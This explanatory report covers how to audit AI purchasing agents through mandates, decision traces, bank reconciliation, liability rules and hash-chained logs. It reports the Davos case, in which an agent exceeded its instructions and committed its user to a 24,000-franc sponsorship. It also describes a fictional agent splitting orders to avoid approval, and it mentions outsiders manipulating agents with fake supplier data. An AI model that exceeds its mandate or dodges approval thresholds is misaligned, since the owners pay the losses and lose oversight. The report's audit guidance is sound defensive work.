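# Auditing an AI Purchasing Agent: What Its Purchase Records and Decision Traces Can and Cannot Reveal

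## Purchasing agents, the records they leave and the worked example

A purchasing agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that selects goods or suppliers and places orders or payments without a person approving each one. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to other software, so that its output can search a catalogue, send a message or submit an order. Consumer versions already exist. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Amazon's assistant Rufus can track a product's price and buy it when the price reaches a set level. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told CBS News that buying through autonomous agents "isn't mainstream yet".

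An audit of a purchasing agent compares what the agent bought with what its owner allowed and expected. Auditors have long done the same for employees and ordinary software. With a conventional reordering program, they can also read the rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as ordering 100 units from a named supplier when stock falls below 50. An agent has no such rule in its code. According to Luo and Leon-Garcia's *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a conventional program's normal behaviour stays largely within explicit code, while an agent proposes actions from a probabilistic range that shifts with the context. Two identical requests can therefore lead to different orders, so an auditor has to work from the records to find out what happened.

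### From request to payment

Suppose a factory's maintenance team needs 30 filter cartridges. The agent receives the request as a message or a signal from the stock system, and the request's exact wording is the first record worth keeping. The agent acts under a mandate, which is its recorded authority to buy and sets out what it may buy, from whom, up to what amount and until when. This factory's mandate lets the agent spend up to $5,000 per order with suppliers on an approved list.

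The agent then searches for suppliers by calling a tool, a function in other software that the agent runs by sending a structured request. The tool returns three offers for the same product with the same delivery date, in this order: supplier A at $26 a cartridge, B at $25 and C at $27. The query and the returned list go into the decision trace, which records the steps before a purchase: the inputs the agent read, the tools it called, the results they returned and the text it wrote.

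How much of this survives depends on how the company sets up its logging. Luo and Leon-Garcia want traces to link the prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, policy decisions and delegations that led to an action, so that a reviewer can reconstruct the path to a decision. They also accept redaction, time limits on storage and summaries in place of full text, because traces can hold sensitive material. But if the summary keeps only the winning offer, nobody can later establish that B was cheaper or that A was at the top of the list.

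The agent then picks supplier A and writes that A "offers reliable quality and prompt delivery". This sentence is the stated reason, the explanation the agent writes for a choice, which may or may not be what produced the choice. The agent could have picked A because it was at the top of the list and still written the same sentence.

Before the order goes out, a policy check compares its $780 total with the $5,000 limit. The total is below the limit, so no person reviews the order. Luo and Leon-Garcia build a similar step into a procurement scenario. When a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold, the system stops and passes the terms, the evidence on the supplier and the market analysis to the procurement director. Routine reorders go ahead without human review. The audit trail in the scenario covers supplier evaluations, negotiation steps and human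 decisions. The scenario is an illustration and their prototype is a small feasibility test, so their work shows what a company could record but not whether companies do record it.

The order creates an entry in the purchase log, which records the item, supplier, price, time, approval and payment reference for each order and payment. The supplier sends a confirmation. When the cartridges arrive, warehouse staff count them and fill in a goods-received note. The supplier sends an invoice, the company pays it, and the payment appears on the bank statement. The warehouse note, the supplier's documents and the bank statement all come from outside the agent, so they are useful for checking the log, which the agent's own software may have written.

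Purchases from outside merchants can leave a further set of records. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for payments by AI agents, which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, and it sets out the steps as follows:

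- The agent repeats back what it expects to buy, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check.
- The user signs an open Checkout Mandate, which lists the conditions a purchase must meet. One of the protocol's examples is a pair of concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000.
- The agent looks for a purchase that fits. If the request names no specific product, the merchant can insist that the user come back and confirm.
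- Once the agent finds a fitting cart, which the merchant signs as a commitment to supply it, the mandate closes on that cart.
- A Payment Mandate passes through the same two stages, from a budget and a list of permitted payment methods to an exact amount tied to the cart.
- A checkout receipt and a payment receipt record the outcome.

AP2 calls each of these signed documents a "mandate". The open ones correspond to the agent's mandate in the general sense, while a closed one is closer to an order. To protect privacy, the protocol sends the documents to different parties. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, and the Payment Mandate goes to the firm that supplies the payment credentials, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. An auditor may therefore have to collect the chain from more than one party.

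The auditor can use the chain to check that the tickets met the user's conditions and that the payment matched the cart, but the chain does not record the offers that the agent passed over. A pair of tickets at $990 satisfies the mandate even if an equally good pair was on sale for $700, and only the decision trace could show whether the agent saw the cheaper pair.

### Violations, anomalies and poor choices

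Something can be wrong with a purchase in several ways, and each calls for a different test.

A violation is a purchase that breaks a written rule or exceeds the mandate. To find one, the auditor needs the rule and the facts. An anomaly is a purchase or sequence of steps that differs from an expected pattern, whether or not it is wrong. To find one, the auditor needs a baseline, which is the past or peer behaviour that an anomaly detector compares with new behaviour. Sometimes only the sequence is unusual. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of a database read that is harmless alone but may indicate a data leak when a message to an outsider follows it. A poor choice is a purchase that serves the buyer worse than another offer available at the time. It may break no rule and look entirely normal, as the cartridge order does.

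| Purchase | Breaks a rule? | Looks unusual? | Worse than an available offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $9,000 machine part, ordered as two lots of $4,500 on one day to avoid approval | Yes | Often | No |
| The usual gloves at the usual price, from a supplier that left the approved list last month | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| An emergency pump at ten times the normal order value, with a manager's approval | No | Yes | No |
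| 30 cartridges from supplier A at $26, when supplier B asked $25 | No | No | Yes |

A rule test can catch the split machine part and the gloves. An anomaly detector would probably flag the pump, where nothing is wrong, and miss the gloves, because the company has bought them from that supplier for years. Neither method would catch the cartridges, because no rule requires the agent to take the lowest of several acceptable offers and an order for $780 looks like hundreds of others. A company could write such a rule, but to apply it, the company would need the rejected offers and a way to decide when a more expensive offer is worth its price.

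Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the payment-dispute firm Chargebacks911, calls part of this gap "intent drift". In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, he describes an agent that stays within its permissions but still produces a result the user did not expect or would not accept. He warns that outsiders could cause this deliberately by faking supplier attributes or distorting price signals, and that the purchase would still look authorised and compliant with policy. Kossmann's firm earns its money from disputed payments and he gives no figures, so the interview does not show how common the problem is, though it is hard to dispute that it could happen. His remedy is to demand detailed logs of why an agent selected a supplier or changed a vendor, but these help only to the extent that the logged reasons are the real ones.

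A systematic preference is a consistent bias in the agent's choices, for example towards the first supplier listed. One overpriced box of cartridges hardly matters, but the losses add up when the agent makes the same kind of choice every time. No single purchase reveals the preference. Anomaly detection also tends to miss it, because if the agent has favoured the first supplier since the day it started, its past behaviour includes the bias and the detector treats it as normal. Comparing many decisions can reveal the preference, as can re-running decisions with the suppliers in a different order.

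### The Davos sponsorship

A case from January 2026 shows how an agent can commit its user to a large sum without leaving an ordinary purchase record. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, he asked an agent one evening to arrange it and went to bed. The agent, which ran on Shortwave's automation platform Tasklet, searched the internet overnight for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place, but it had also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship, against Heyneman's original instructions. He could not pay that amount. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

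Reports differ on the amount. The Star gives 24,000 francs and converts it to about $31,000. CBS News, which credits the Times for the story, gives $30,000, mentions no francs, and describes the sum as the fee for a speaking slot. The franc figure is the better one to use because it is more exact and appears in the fuller account, though $30,000 is a fair rounding of the converted sum. Both reports draw on the Times, so they do not corroborate each other. Hoffman (2026), in *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail*, interviewed Heyneman that same week and confirms that he was in Davos. He told her that he had paid €1,800 for a roundtable there, which may be part of the €4,000. The interview does not cover the agent or the sponsorship.

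A purchase log might not have recorded the 24,000-franc commitment. The agent made it in a conversation and Heyneman never paid the bill, so a log that only creates entries for payments would show at most the fee for attending. The evidence would be in the decision trace, which would include the text of his request, the messages in both directions, the first mention of a price, and the message in which the agent accepted it. If an agent can negotiate, its purchase log therefore needs an entry for every commitment, including those that haven't led to a payment.

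The same trace could settle what kind of fault this was. By the Times account, the agent violated its instructions. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither report reproduces the prompt. If the user set a spending limit, the agent broke it. If the user told the agent to get a speaking slot by any means and also to avoid large costs, the agent had no consistent standard to follow, and an auditor would also have to record a defect in the mandate. In The Star, Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but having a person check each one before sending it. That check would have stopped the sponsorship, which a later audit could not do. Who bears the loss is a separate question. American Express has announced protection for eligible customers against agent error, but it applies to charges,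 and a promise in a text message is not yet a charge.

### A quarter with known faults

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults the records contain, so nobody can tell what share of them a test has found. This report therefore uses a fictional company, agent and figures, with faults included deliberately so that we can count how many each test catches and misses.

A manufacturer's purchasing agent logs 12,000 orders in one quarter, worth $9 million in all, or $750 on average. It may spend up to $5,000 per order without approval. Twenty-four of the logged orders, one in 500, are faulty:

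- Ten are duplicates. Each repeats an earlier order for goods that the company needed only once, and the invoice details differ slightly, so that the two entries do not match exactly.
- Eight are parts of larger purchases, which the agent split so that each part stayed under the $5,000 limit.
- Six went to a supplier that the company had removed from its approved list.

All 24 are violations, but they cause different kinds of harm. A duplicate costs its full price if the company pays for it and cannot return the goods. A split purchase may cost nothing extra, because the company wanted the goods, but it denies the manager the chance to refuse or to ask for a better price. The harm from an order to a removed supplier depends on why the supplier was removed, which could be anything from late deliveries to fraud.

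The agent made 12,002 purchases, but two have no entry in the log, so no test that uses only the log can find them.

The agent also systematically favours the first supplier listed. It does this in 3,000 of the logged orders and pays 4% too much on them. At the average order value, those orders total $2.25 million and the overpayment is about $90,000, or 1% of the quarter's spending. The overpayment is about $30 per order, the same as on the box of cartridges.

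## Deciding what to audit against and how often

An auditor can test an agent's purchase only against a standard that existed at the time of the purchase. "Buy office supplies sensibly" is too vague to be one, because careful people could disagree about whether a $900 chair is an office supply or what pens should cost. Internal auditors face the same problem in other fields. In Wamsley's *AI in Public Sector Procurement* (2025), Emily Fiocco, chief audit executive at Oregon's Department of Early Learning and Care, describes checking whether an area has an enforceable policy. If it has none, her organisation must either accept the risk or turn the area into "something auditable".

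### Turning an instruction into criteria

Lawyers also recommend precise instructions, because they are easier to defend in a dispute. A legal alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, advises providers of agent payments to specify the type of transaction, the amount, the permitted merchants or categories and the timing. They should also state how much discretion the agent has over anything the user did not mention. For the office supplies, a company could write:

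| Subject | Criterion | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $200 per order and $1,500 per month, including tax and delivery. Orders to one supplier within five days count as one order. | Purchase log, invoices |
| Category | Only product codes on a dated list, such as paper, toner and pens | Product code of each item |
| Supplier | On the approved list at the time of the order | Every dated version of the list |
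| Expiry | No orders after 31 December 2027 | Time of each order |
| Good choice | At most 3% above the cheapest offer that met the specification and delivery date, unless a listed exception applies | Every offer the agent received |

A simple program can check the amount, category, supplier and expiry. It is harder to check whether the agent chose well, because that depends on offers that the purchase log leaves out. The agent can also meet the cheapest-offer criterion by asking only one supplier. The company can prevent this by requiring at least three offers or by checking some prices independently.

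The cartridge order was 4% above the cheapest offer, so it would fail a 3% tolerance but pass a 5% one. All 3,000 orders that favoured the first supplier would also pass at 5%, and the company would still lose about $90,000. A second limit of 0.5% on the average overpayment across all orders would expose the loss.

The manufacturer had neither limit during the quarter, so its auditor can report these orders as poor choices but not as violations, and can recommend a limit for the next quarter.

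No list of criteria will cover everything. The alert on Mondaq describes a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said the connection had to be long enough to make, because nobody would think to say so. An auditor who finds such a case should record a gap in the mandate and propose a minimum connection time.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

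Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* describes a hypothetical consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair that is within budget but that they would never have chosen. The purchase may well be authorised, because the consumer let the agent choose.

Under US law, the main question is whether the agent had authority. *The Next AI Frontier*, by payment lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts express authority, such as an instruction to buy two tickets for a particular concert at up to $400 each, with implied authority, such as a standing request for the regular groceries, which leaves the agent some discretion. Apparent authority exists when the owner's conduct gives an outsider good reason to think that the agent has authority to act. The firm noted that courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal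 Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and possibly lead to litigation. Lawyers can therefore offer only likely interpretations of how the existing rules apply to agents.

For credit cards, a federal rule called Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. But according to *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes with official commentary, a cardholder who gives the card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The passage does not mention software. If an agent counts as such a person, the cardholder pays. If it is merely the cardholder's tool, the purchase is the cardholder's own, and the cardholder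 probably still pays. A consumer who discovers a fault should therefore notify the card issuer as well as switch off the agent.

The consumer can also dispute the charge as a billing error. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, billing errors include charges for goods that the consumer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, such as the wrong item or quantity. They do not include complaints about the quality of goods the consumer accepted. The procedure is therefore a weak basis for complaint if the shop sends the exact shoes the agent ordered. According to the alert on Mondaq, some consumers are likely to present simple dislike as a delivery problem, and in practice the merchant would bear that loss.

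As a third route, the consumer can raise against the card issuer any claim they have against the merchant. They must first try to settle with the merchant, and can claim no more than the amount still unpaid on the purchase. In general, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state law.

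Debit cards and bank transfers fall under Regulation E. Bankers Compliance's *Regulation E* quotes the regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer, which excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, until the consumer tells the bank that person is no longer authorised. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the limits for unauthorised transfers. The consumer is liable for at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 after that. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, they may also be liable for transfers made after those 60 days, with no fixed cap.

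Some banks' contracts now make customers bear the risk of their agents' transactions. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 treat every transaction that a customer's agent starts as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan Chase's terms from January 2027 have a similar effect, though Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab also refuse to let outside agents log in as the customer. When an agent does log in this way, the bank cannot distinguish it from the customer and keeps no separate trail for it, so an auditor can't tell from the bank's records which of them made a payment.

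Businesses have less protection. The $50 cap applies to business cards, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company. The billing-error procedure applies only to consumer credit. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. Business payment orders and wire transfers come under state law, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. According to the alert on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

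The manufacturer will therefore probably bear any loss from its 24 faulty orders, unless a supplier takes the goods back or the agent's provider is liable under its contract. If the manufacturer blames the provider, the outcome will depend on what the manufacturer told the agent and what records exist.

Liability can change if an outsider took control of the agent, because the commentary on Regulation Z treats purchases someone makes through fraud as unauthorised. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* warns that three cases may look alike early in a dispute: a legitimate agent that misread its instructions, an agent under a criminal's control, and a criminal's agent posing as a legitimate one. Auditors should report which case the evidence supports, because that may determine who pays.

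### Card-network rules and American Express's cover

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card issuer can often reverse it and pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that, under network rules, the merchant can resist by proving that the cardholder authorised the purchase. According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa now requires firms that provide agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match the instruction and keep records. A firm that complies will probably avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it.

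Chargebacks911, which sells dispute services, complains that the payments industry has largely failed to settle who is liable when an agent buys something (The Paypers, *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*). Visa's requirements fit that complaint, because they concern proof of what the user authorised, which does not establish who should pay when the agent chooses badly within the user's limits.

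American Express has promised more with its Intent Intelligence framework, published in October 2026, but it told a trade publication that the framework had no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The framework starts with the customer's instruction and conditions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget. Once the customer approves them, the system creates an identifier and a digital token, which the agent uses to obtain a payment credential in place of the card number. Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports an example from Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express, in which a customer asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent tries to order from Adidas, and the system blocks the purchase.

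The framework would support the company's protection against agent error, which it announced in April. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* still describes this protection as a future benefit, with full terms to come. The preliminary terms apply to US cards that American Express itself issues. The agent must be registered with the company, which must have received the instruction that the customer approved. The customer must start a return first, where possible. The protection would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

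American Express may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. That could exclude the running shoes, since the consumer asked for the "best deal". It could also exclude an example in Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust*, in which a customer asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and the agent books one beside a busy street. "Quiet" may be as hard to verify as "really nice", whereas a customer who asked for a room facing the courtyard would have a stronger case. Whether the customer gets the money back may therefore depend on the same precision that lets an auditor test the purchase.

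ConsumerAffairs advises consumers to keep a record of the instructions they gave the agent, its spending limits and their approvals, and to describe accurately what they authorised and what the agent did.

### What a quarterly audit costs in delay

Suppose a company audits its agent every 91-day quarter, and the report comes out 30 days after the quarter ends. A fault that starts at a random moment runs for an average of 45.5 days before the quarter ends and another 30 before anyone reads about it, or 75.5 days in total. A fault that starts on the first day runs for 121 days.

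At $1,000 a day, the average loss is $75,500 and the largest is $121,000. The manufacturer's preference for the first supplier costs nearly $1,000 a day ($90,000 over 91 days, or $989 a day).

In general, the average delay is half the audit period plus the reporting time, and the longest is the whole period plus the reporting time:

| Timetable | Average delay | Longest delay | Average loss at $1,000 a day |
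|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, report after 30 days | 75.5 days | 121 days | $75,500 |
| Monthly (30 days), report after 10 days | 25 days | 40 days | $25,000 |
| Daily, review one day later | 1.5 days | 2 days | $1,500 |

These figures assume that the test detects the fault the first time and that the company stops it on the day of the report. Testing more often does not help if the test cannot detect the fault. A check for identical entries would miss the manufacturer's ten inexact duplicates whether it ran daily or quarterly.

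Delay can also cost the buyer the right to dispute a charge. Regulation Z gives consumers 60 days from the date the card issuer sends the first statement showing a billing error, and the issuer must receive the written notice within that time. Take the 91 days from 1 April to 30 June, with a statement on the last day of each month and an audit report on 30 July:

- For April's charges, the deadline is 29 June, before the quarter has even ended.
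- For May's charges, it is 30 July, the day of the report.
- For June's charges, it is 29 August, which leaves 30 days.

A household that checked its agent's purchases quarterly would thus miss the deadline to dispute April's charges and have only a few hours left to dispute May's. If it compared each statement with its instructions within a week, it would have more than seven weeks left to write to the issuer. For errors in bank payments, Regulation E gives consumers 60 days from the statement to give notice, orally or in writing, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

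The manufacturer cannot rely on these consumer deadlines. It has to find its own deadlines in its card agreement, bank contract and supplier terms, and it should ask its card issuer for the network's time limit on each type of dispute. Return periods may be even shorter. If a supplier accepts returns for 30 days after an order, a report issued 30 days after the quarter ends comes too late to return anything ordered before the quarter's last day.

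### Quarterly and continuous tests

Continuous auditing means testing records as they arrive or shortly afterwards. Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early version in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), based on their work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Their system monitored data from large computer systems, applied auditor-defined rules and alerted the auditors to problems. They counted a daily analysis as continuous. Daily testing is often sufficient for purchases too, because a company can usually still cancel an order the next day.

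Tests of amount, category, supplier and expiry belong in this daily cycle, as do searches for duplicates and split orders if the program compares each order with those from previous days. These tests cost little to run, but someone has to read the results. The manufacturer's agent places about 132 orders a day, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of sound orders produces one or two false alarms daily. If nobody reviews the flagged orders until the quarter ends, the company still has the quarterly delay despite paying for continuous testing.

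Auditors should also compare the purchase log with each bank or card statement as soon as the statement arrives, usually monthly. The period for disputing a charge often starts on that date, and the comparison can reveal purchases that are missing from the log.

Other tests need many decisions or a lot of human time, and suit a quarterly cycle. An auditor looking for a systematic preference will learn little from one day's orders, where chance could explain why the agent chose the first supplier so often. A quarter's 12,000 orders make it much easier to tell a preference from chance. Re-running a set of decisions, reading stated reasons and examining a sample of purchases that no test flagged also suit a quarterly cycle. The auditor can detect a preference sooner by repeating the preference test every month on the latest three months of orders, but a preference that began last week will barely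 show among the older orders.

Current advice to internal auditors leaves the timetable fairly open. Wamsley, writing for the Institute of Internal Auditors, relays the accounting firm PwC's recommendations, which include periodic reviews of how procurement departments follow recognised frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. These reviews would focus mostly on controls for high-impact AI models. PwC also recommends that auditors help compile an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. For a purchasing agent, that inventory could record the model version, instructions, tools and supplier list, so that an auditor would know when one of them changed.

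### Events that should trigger an audit

Some audits should follow an event rather than a schedule. Fiocco says Oregon's state authorities have told her department to accept all the risk from AI, with possible spot checks after something like a data release. An audit after an incident is useful, but a company knows in advance about many of the changes that could cause a fault, so it can often act before any harm occurs.

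Suppose a new model version goes live on day 20 of the quarter and immediately starts to cost the company $1,000 a day. The quarterly report arrives on day 121, after a loss of $101,000. An audit that began on the day of the change and took five days would limit the loss to $5,000, and a test before the release could prevent it altogether. Four kinds of change justify an audit of this sort:

- A new model version can alter the agent's choices even if its instructions stay the same. The company should re-run a fixed set of past decisions on the old and new versions and compare the results.
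- Changed instructions may conflict with the mandate or with each other. The auditor should compare the old and new texts, check that every criterion still applies, and test purchases just below and just above each limit.
- A new tool may let the agent commit money in a new way, as text messaging did in the Davos case. The auditor needs to know what the tool can commit the company to, and whether the logs capture its use.
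- A new supplier list should reach the agent as soon as it takes effect. The auditor can request a product that only a removed supplier sells and see whether the agent tries to order it. Such a test might have prevented the manufacturer's six orders to a removed supplier.

Larger changes should get larger audits. Removing one supplier may need an hour of testing, while a new model could affect every decision and needs a much larger set of tests.

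Companies need regular audits because they won't hear about every change. A provider may update a model without telling its customers, and a supplier can rewrite its product descriptions in a way that attracts the agent. Recording the model version with each decision would reveal some unannounced updates, but only if the provider changes the version name when it changes the model.

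## Checking that the purchase records are complete and unaltered

The manufacturer's log is missing two of the agent's 12,002 purchases, so the auditor has to check for missing entries before testing the ones in the log. The auditor also needs to know whether each entry has enough detail to test and whether anyone has changed it since the purchase.

### What each record should contain

General standards for managing AI leave this detail to the company. In Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, a review of 24 papers and official documents, the authors found that frameworks from bodies such as NIST define obligations but do not specify what evidence a company must capture to replay a disputed action. For purchases, a company can work backwards from the questions an auditor will ask:

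| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the cartridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate version | What could the agent buy at that moment? | Version 7: up to $5,000 per order, approved suppliers only |
| Policy version and result | Which checks ran, and did the order pass? | $780 is below $5,000: passed |
| Model version and instructions | Which system made the choice? | Model name, release and full instructions |
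| Inputs seen | What did the agent know? | The request for 30 cartridges and the supplier search results |
| Options rejected | Was there a better offer? | B at $25, C at $27 |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Supplier search, then order submission, with the details sent each time |
| Approval | Who approved the order, or why did nobody have to? | Below the limit, so no approval needed |
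| Order number | Which supplier documents belong to this purchase? | The number on the confirmation and invoice |
| Payment reference | Which payment settled it? | The reference on the bank statement |

The record should also hold the stated reason, although an auditor cannot assume that it is the real one.

A version number may not show which rules were in force. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which proposes a way to grade the independence of AI audits, cites a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules unloaded, without any warning. The company should therefore record which rules the software loaded and the result of each check.

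The timing of each record also matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a collection of designs for agent software, describes an audit trail with one entry before each action, one after it and one if it fails. If the software wrote only the later entry, it could send an order and crash before logging it. With the earlier entry, the auditor would at least find an attempted order with no recorded outcome.

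*Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a much shorter record for each event: a transaction number, the type of event, who reported it, the time, and a code calculated from the full details, which the company stores separately. The event types run from the first request to the settlement of the payment but do not include delivery, so a company that buys physical goods would have to add it.

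### Saving the supplier list and budget

The approved supplier list and the remaining budget change over time, so the company must save them as they stood when the agent made each decision. Suppose the company removed a supplier on 14 May. An order placed with that supplier on 10 May was valid, but one placed on 20 May was a violation. An auditor who has only July's list would treat both as violations. If the company had put the supplier back on the list in June, both would look valid.

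Budgets raise the same problem. Suppose a department had $600 left for the month when the agent placed the $780 cartridge order, and a $500 refund arrived a week later. The department finishes the month within its budget, and only the balance saved at the time of the order shows that the agent overspent.

The company should also save the copy of the list that the agent read, since it may differ from the official one. The saved copy could explain the manufacturer's six orders to a removed supplier. If it still included the supplier, the company had failed to send the update. If it was current, the agent ignored it and the policy check did not stop the orders. To save space, the company can store each version of the list once and put the version number in each order's record.

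### Matching the log against outside records

An auditor can find a purchase with no log entry only by using a record that someone else made. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) explains that when software logs its own access to a database, the remaining records cannot reveal an access it never logged. Doğru's proposal, an early draft of an internet standard, compares the log with the database's own activity counts and reports what is unmatched in either.

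For purchases, bank and card statements can take the place of those counts. The manufacturer's auditor would proceed as follows:

- Get a list of the company's accounts and cards directly from the bank and card issuer, identify those the agent can use, and obtain their full statements.
- Look for a payment for each log entry, using the payment reference first and then the supplier, amount and date.
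- Look for a log entry for each payment, and use each entry only once unless the company paid for that order in instalments.
- Explain every leftover item individually.

Suppose the manufacturer has paid for 11,850 of its 12,000 logged orders by the end of the quarter, and the statements list 11,852 payments. The auditor first looks for a payment matching each logged order and finds 150 orders without one. The accounts department has an unpaid invoice for each. The auditor then looks for a log entry matching each payment and finds two payments without one, which are the two unlogged purchases.

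Comparing totals would have missed the two payments. With 12,000 orders and 11,852 payments, the company would appear to have 148 unpaid orders, which is normal at the end of a quarter. A random sample of 100 payments would probably have missed them too, because it has only a 1.7% chance of including either one. A program can compare all the payments, so there is little reason to use a sample.

The auditor still has to find out what happened. The logging software may have crashed, the agent may have agreed to the purchase in a message, or an employee may have used the agent's card. Doğru's draft forbids presenting a missing record as proof of intent or of a breach, and the same caution makes sense here.

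Some apparent gaps are false alarms. Doğru added a rule about timing after a three-second difference between two clocks put a record outside the period under review, making genuine activity look unlogged. Card payments can take days to appear on a statement, so an order from the last evening of June may show up in July. The auditor should set the permitted delay in advance, along with rules for refunds, fees and single payments that cover several orders. If the only matching entry lies just outside the period, Doğru would class the item as undecided until someone resolves it.

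Loose matching rules can hide an unlogged payment. The manufacturer places hundreds of orders for around $750, so if the auditor accepts any order within ten days and $50 of a payment, an unlogged payment could match an unrelated order.

#### When the outside record is incomplete

Suppose the agent had made one of the two unlogged purchases through an online wallet that nobody had mentioned to the auditor. The bank statement would show only a transfer to the wallet, so the comparison would find the other purchase and miss this one. Supplier statements and the warehouse's goods-received notes can fill some of these gaps:

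| Unlogged purchase | Bank or card statement | Supplier statement | Goods-received note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods delivered and paid for from a known account | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| Goods delivered but not yet paid for | Misses it | Shows it | Shows it |
| A software subscription paid for from a known account | Shows it | Shows it | Misses it |
| Goods delivered and paid for through an unknown wallet | Misses it | Shows it | Shows it |
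| A promise to pay, with no delivery or payment yet | Misses it | May show it | Misses it |

These results depend on the supplier listing every order and the warehouse recording every delivery. The auditor can request open orders only from suppliers that someone at the company knows about, so all three comparisons could miss a commitment like Heyneman's in Davos until the organiser demanded payment.

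Matching also says nothing about whether a purchase was proper. All 24 of the manufacturer's faulty orders have log entries, and their payments match.

### Detecting changes to the log

A company can use a hash to make later changes to its log detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different one. If the hash function is secure, nobody can in practice find a second text with the same hash.

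Take three orders: cartridges for $780, gloves for $310 and pump seals for $1,200. Hashes from the widely used SHA-256 function have 64 characters, so the example uses invented codes of four. To build a hash chain, the logging software does the following:

- It hashes the cartridge record and stores the result, 7a3f.
- It joins 7a3f to the glove record and hashes them together, which gives c20b.
- It joins c20b to the seal record and hashes them together, which gives 91de.

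If someone changes $780 to $680, the first record no longer produces 7a3f. If someone deletes the gloves record, joining 7a3f to the seal record does not produce 91de. Swapping two records also breaks the chain.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by changing the price and recalculating all three codes. They can also delete the record for the seals, because the first two records still form a valid chain. The company therefore needs a copy of the latest code kept outside its control, such as with its audit firm or on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single participant can easily rewrite. If that copy is 91de and the company's log now ends in another code, the auditor knows that the log has changed.

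A witness also limits backdating. If a hash of the mandate reached the witness on 3 June, that proves the company had written the mandate by then and didn't write it in July to excuse a June purchase. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft standard for publishing hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain, gives a similar example, in which regulators want to know whether an AI laboratory registered its work only after the results were public. The auditor must still check the witness's copy properly. The draft's own test software gets its blockchain data from a single website, which is not enough to confirm a proof under the draft's rules.

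#### Merkle trees

With a chain, the auditor who checks one order against the witness's code also has to process every record after it. To check the gloves, for example, the auditor needs 7a3f, the glove record and the seal record to arrive at 91de. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids this. Srivastava's version works as follows for the three orders:

- The software hashes the records separately, which gives H1 for the cartridges, H2 for the gloves and H3 for the seals.
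- It joins H1 and H2 and hashes them to get H12. H3 has no partner, so the software joins it to a copy of itself and gets H33.
- It joins H12 and H33 and hashes them to get a single code, the root, which it sends to the witness.

To prove that the log contained the glove order, the company gives the auditor the glove record, H1 and H33. The auditor hashes the record to get H2, combines it with H1 to get H12, combines that with H33, and compares the result with the witness's root. The auditor can do this without seeing the other two orders, which is useful in a dispute with the glove supplier.

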